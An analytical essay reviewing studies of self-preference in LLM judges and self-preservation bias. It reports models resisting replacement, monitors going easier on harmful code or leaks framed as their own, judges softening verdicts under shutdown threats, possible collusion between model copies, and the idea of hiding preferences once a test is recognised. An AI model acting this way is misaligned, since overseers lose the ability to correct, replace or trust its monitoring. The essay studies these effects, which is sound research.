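If a judge favours its own outputs because the text is familiar, it should favour more predictable text in general, including text by other authors who write the way it does. Changing only the label that names the author should make no difference.

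Alternatively, a model may have learned a habit of speaking well of whatever is identified as its own in the conversation. Models learn from text by people, who often present themselves and their work in a good light. A judge with this habit would favor an output because of a label or an assigned name, even a false one, whether or not it had anything to gain.

Self-preference may also come from a model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already committed to in a conversation. If so, the bias should be strong when the model judges work from its own earlier turn. It should disappear in a fresh context, unless the prompt describes an earlier decision for the judge to defend.

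Finally, the judge may favour its own work because the work's success would serve a goal it is pursuing. It would need to know or guess that the work was its own, but being told so should inform it about as well as seeing the work in an earlier turn. Its bias should also be stronger when it has more to gain, which none of the other three readings predicts.

The table compares these readings with the main experiments. "Compatible" means that a reading allows the result without giving a reason to expect it.

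| Result | Familiar text | Habit about "mine" | Consistency | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most open judges chose their own answers and equally predictable answers by others at similar rates (Wataoka and colleagues) | Expected | Not explained | Not explained | Not explained |
| Large judges backed their own wrong answers more than other models' (Roytburg and colleagues) | Expected | Only if they recognised them | Not explained | Only if they recognised them |
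| Judges gave their own unlabelled story selections no reliable bonus on average (Chae and colleagues) | Unclear, without perplexities | Expected | Expected | Compatible, if they did not recognise them |
| The label "your own selection" raised scores for identical work (Chae and colleagues) | Not explained | Expected | Partly, since the label describes an earlier choice | Compatible |
| Preference followed an assigned identity, even an invented one (Lehr and colleagues) | Not explained | Expected | Not explained | Compatible, if the goal follows the name |
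| Ratings rose for a model's own work in its earlier turn, while stated authorship did little (Khullar and colleagues) | Not on its own | Fits poorly | Expected | Fits poorly |
| Models accepted good edits to their drafts about as often as fresh models did (Guey and Bougault) | No prediction | Weakly against | Weakly against | Weakly against |

No single explanation accounts for every result, and several causes may operate at once. Familiarity best explains the preference in judges that read unlabelled text, and consistency best explains it in models that rate what they have just written. The two experiments with labels and assigned identities come closest to favouritism in the everyday sense, and both fit a habit of favouring whatever is called "mine". Neither shows that the judge's model has a goal, because the researchers never changed what it would gain.

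Another result from Lehr and colleagues is better explained by the habit than by a goal. They repeated the word-association task with the names of companies and their chief executives. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google on 97.9% of the words when the prompt called it ChatGPT, and on 10.0% when the prompt called it Gemini. With the executives, it preferred Google's Sundar Pichai to OpenAI's Sam Altman under both names, but it chose Altman for 38.0% of the words as ChatGPT and 9.0% as Gemini. The identity shifted a preference that the model already had, perhaps from how often and how favourably people write about the two men. Sorting a list of words does nothing for the company that runs the model, even if the model might conceivably gain from that company's success.

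The drop in feasibility scores for research proposals is slightly hard to explain by either a habit or a goal. A judge with the goal of making its own proposal win had no obvious reason to lower that score, though doing so might not have conflicted with that goal, because the overall score still rose.

### What the researchers themselves claim

Most of the researchers who measured these effects do not attribute interests to the models. Panickssery and colleagues say they use "self" in a prosaic sense rather than an intentional one. Their hypothesis that models favour their own texts because they recognise them goes further than the prosaic definition. If true, it would meet the condition about ownership, but it does not include any gain for the model.

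Lehr and colleagues use the stronger term "self-love", but write that their results imply neither sentience nor agency and describe what they found as mimicry. One reason they give for expecting no such bias is that self-love in people probably evolved because it helped them survive, and language models have not been through that kind of selection. They still worry that more capable models could carry an association between "self" and "good" into tasks where the models pursue goals, and so lean towards keeping themselves running. Their experiments do not test whether an interest could develop in this way.

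Khullar and colleagues discuss the most worrying version of the goal reading, in which copies of a model collude. A model monitoring an AI agent might recognise the agent as a copy of itself and deliberately fail to report a harmful action because both share an aim. The researchers think the effect they found is unlikely to have this cause. They compare it to biases in human decisions, such as putting more money into a failing project because one started it, or remembering an option as better because one chose it.

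They add that the consequences are similar, since in both cases a monitor is more lenient towards actions it recognises as its own. In one of their settings, a model was five times as likely to approve a code patch that followed malicious planted instructions when the patch appeared as its own work. In another, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when the leak was in its own earlier turn. This second scenario included a threat to replace the model, so the model had something at stake, but the threat was the same in both formats and can't explain why the ratings differed.

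Their view about the cause of the bias is a judgement, since no experiment in the study tests for a shared aim, but it is reasonable. A colluding monitor should rate an action more leniently when told that a copy of itself took it, yet telling these models that they had written the code changed their ratings very little.

### People also favour what is theirs for no gain

People certainly have interests, but they also show biases much like these without gaining from them. They tend to like the letters of their own name, especially their initials, more than other people like those letters. In experiments that the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues published in 1971, schoolboys gave more money to members of their own group than to outsiders. The researchers had formed the groups on trivial grounds, and no boy could give money to himself.

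Evidence that a model habitually favours its own outputs is not evidence that it has no interests, even if the favouritism brings it no gain. The habit and a real interest can exist in the same mind, and the habit may even have grown out of the interest.

But the human cases also weaken the inference from self-preference to self-interest. We know people have interests because they plan, avoid harm, give things up to get what they want, and change their behaviour when the rewards change, not because they prefer certain letters of the alphabet. Whether there is similar evidence for language models is disputed. A model could also have picked up the habit of self-preference from human writing without the needs that may have produced it in people.

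The strength of the inference depends on how much more common self-preference is among systems with a stake than among systems without one. Bayes' rule gives the updated probability:

P(stake | bias) = P(bias | stake) × P(stake) / P(bias)

Self-preference is weak evidence that a model has a stake in its work, because familiar style, habit and consistency also produce it. To take invented numbers, if someone gives a 10% chance to a model having a stake, and expects self-preference in 90% of models that have one and 70% of models that don't, observing it raises their estimate to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.63), or 12.5%. Favour that rises and falls with the model's gain would be stronger evidence. If they expect that pattern in 60% of models with a stake and 10% of models without, observing it raises the estimate from 10% to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09), or 40%.

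### Changing the stakes while the work stays the same

A decisive experiment would vary what the judge's model stands to gain while keeping the work and the label fixed. It could reuse the story selections. A judge would score the same selection under the label "your own selection" or "another language model", as before, and the prompt would include one of three statements: the score has no consequences, a high score keeps the model that made the selection in service, or a high score takes that model out of service.

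The label effect is the score under the "own" label minus the score under the "other" label. The quantity of interest is

gain effect = label effect when a high score helps the author − label effect when a high score harms the author

If the judge merely has a habit of favoring answers labeled "mine", the label effect should stay near the 0.43 points that Chae and colleagues measured, whether a high score helps or harms its model, and the gain effect should be about zero. If the judge wanted its own model to remain in service, the label effect might be 0.8 when a high score helps and −0.2 when it harms, and the gain effect would be the difference, 1.0. A judge that is equally reluctant to see any model retired would change its scores by the same amount under both labels, so subtracting one label's scores from the other's would remove the change.

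Two studies from 2026 each carry out part of this design. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind Bloom, kept the answers fixed and varied the stated consequences for the model that wrote them. Three judges (Qwen 2.5 72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) marked 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe. The system prompt either mentioned no consequences or included one of three statements: that low-scoring models would be retrained, that they would be shut down permanently, or that high-scoring models would reach millions of users.

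The judges rated answers to prompts from two safety benchmarks and MT-bench. On the safety benchmarks, they called fewer answers unsafe on average under each of the three statements. In the largest drop on these benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1 went from calling 33.1% of the subtly harmful answers on one benchmark unsafe to calling 23.3% unsafe under the promise of wide release. The paper's summary gives average drops of 3.0 points for retraining, 2.6 for shutdown and 3.0 for release, but averaging the detailed results for the two safety benchmarks gives 2.2, 1.3 and 1.2 points.

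Gupta and colleagues had expected the promise of release to make judges stricter, and they call the leniency a paradox. The judges may have been favouring the model under review, since a high score would benefit it in all three cases, but in that case the drop should have been largest when the model faced permanent shutdown, and it wasn't. The judges may instead have become more lenient because the prompt contained an extra paragraph headed "important context". A paragraph of the same length about something harmless would have tested this, as would a statement that low scores lead to release.

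No prompt described the answers as the judge's own, so the study can't measure a gain effect. However, Qwen happened to have written all the clearly safe answers, which allows a rough check. If Qwen was protecting its own work, it should have become more lenient towards these answers than the other judges did when the prompt mentioned consequences. On the two safety benchmarks, its "unsafe" verdicts on them fell by an average of 0.9 points, compared with 1.3 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.4 for DeepSeek-R1. Qwen showed no special leniency, but it had called few of these answers unsafe to begin with and may not have recognised them as its own.

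In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave the judge a stake in its decision. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a company must decide whether to replace an AI system with a new one that scores up to five points higher on average. Each of 23 models decided every case twice, once as the old system and once as the new one, with the same benchmark scores. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model keeps the old system when playing it but replaces it when playing the new one.

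Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40%. Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning, had the highest at 77.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest at 3.5%. A model that chose at random would have a rate of 25%, but it would also vote against its assigned role in 25% of scenarios, and the researchers report that the models almost never did this. The models often justified keeping the old system by citing switching costs that the scenario didn't mention, but dismissed such costs when they played the new one.

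This shows that the role changed the decision, but a model in the role of the old system faces replacement, and the prompt also calls that system "your system". The same reversals would appear, without any concern for survival, if the model habitually favored whatever is called "mine", or if it treated its role as an advocate's and argued for its own side.

Migliarini and colleagues added a neutral role, in which the model compares two systems as an outsider. They found that models playing the new system mostly agreed with the neutral verdict, while models playing the old one often did not, and they conclude that resistance to replacement drives most of the bias. But the new system was better on average in every scenario, and when an outsider already favours it, a model playing the new system has little room to show bias towards itself. When the gap in scores was small, GPT-OSS 20B favoured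 the old system in the neutral role, and it departed from that verdict when playing the new system rather than the old one.

Another variation comes closer to changing the stakes alone. When the prompt described the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one, the rate fell from 76.6% to 67.9% for Qwen 3 30B and from 33.2% to 16.7% for the version trained to reason, though the reasoning version's baseline varied widely between runs. If the new system is partly a continuation of the old one, the old one has less to lose, as the goal reading predicts. But the new system is then also partly "mine", so the habit would produce the same change. A fine-tuned version of a system already in use is also probably easier to install, which would make any sensible adviser more willing to switch.

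The researchers also used real model names and published benchmark results. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%. Gemini 2.5 Pro would go out of service either way, so an interest in staying in operation doesn't explain the difference. An interest in the success of Gemini models could explain it, and so could a habit of favouring the name Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted almost any replacement, including models with lower scores, and the researchers suspect that this reflects deference more than sound judgement.

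More reasoning also reduced the bias. GPT-OSS 20B's rate fell from 69.8% with little reasoning to 37.9% with a lot. If a model were working out how to survive, more reasoning should have helped, unless it also realized it was being tested and hid the preference. The researchers take that possibility seriously. When the prompt stated that this was an evaluation, the rate fell to 19.7% for the Qwen model trained to reason but hardly changed for the ordinary version. They write that their measure captures choices, not the motives behind them.

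Combining the two designs would give the missing test, in which the judge scores its own work under both labels while the consequences vary. Even then, a judge with a stake would show no gain effect if it didn't believe the stated consequences, and one without a stake might show a large effect if it treated the prompt as a story about an AI facing shutdown. The judge's written reasoning may not settle the matter either. In *Context Over Content*, a keyword search found no mention of the consequences in any of DeepSeek-R1's 4,560 reasoning traces from prompts that stated them, although its verdicts had shifted.

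Researchers could make it less likely that the judge is acting out a story by having it infer the consequences from ordinary project files, and by checking that the effect persists when the wording and assigned name change. They could also have it judge programs with known test results and offer it a competing incentive in the prompt, such as a bonus for accuracy. If the judge gave up accuracy only when an error would benefit its own model, neither a preference for familiar text nor a habit of praising what is "mine" would explain the result.
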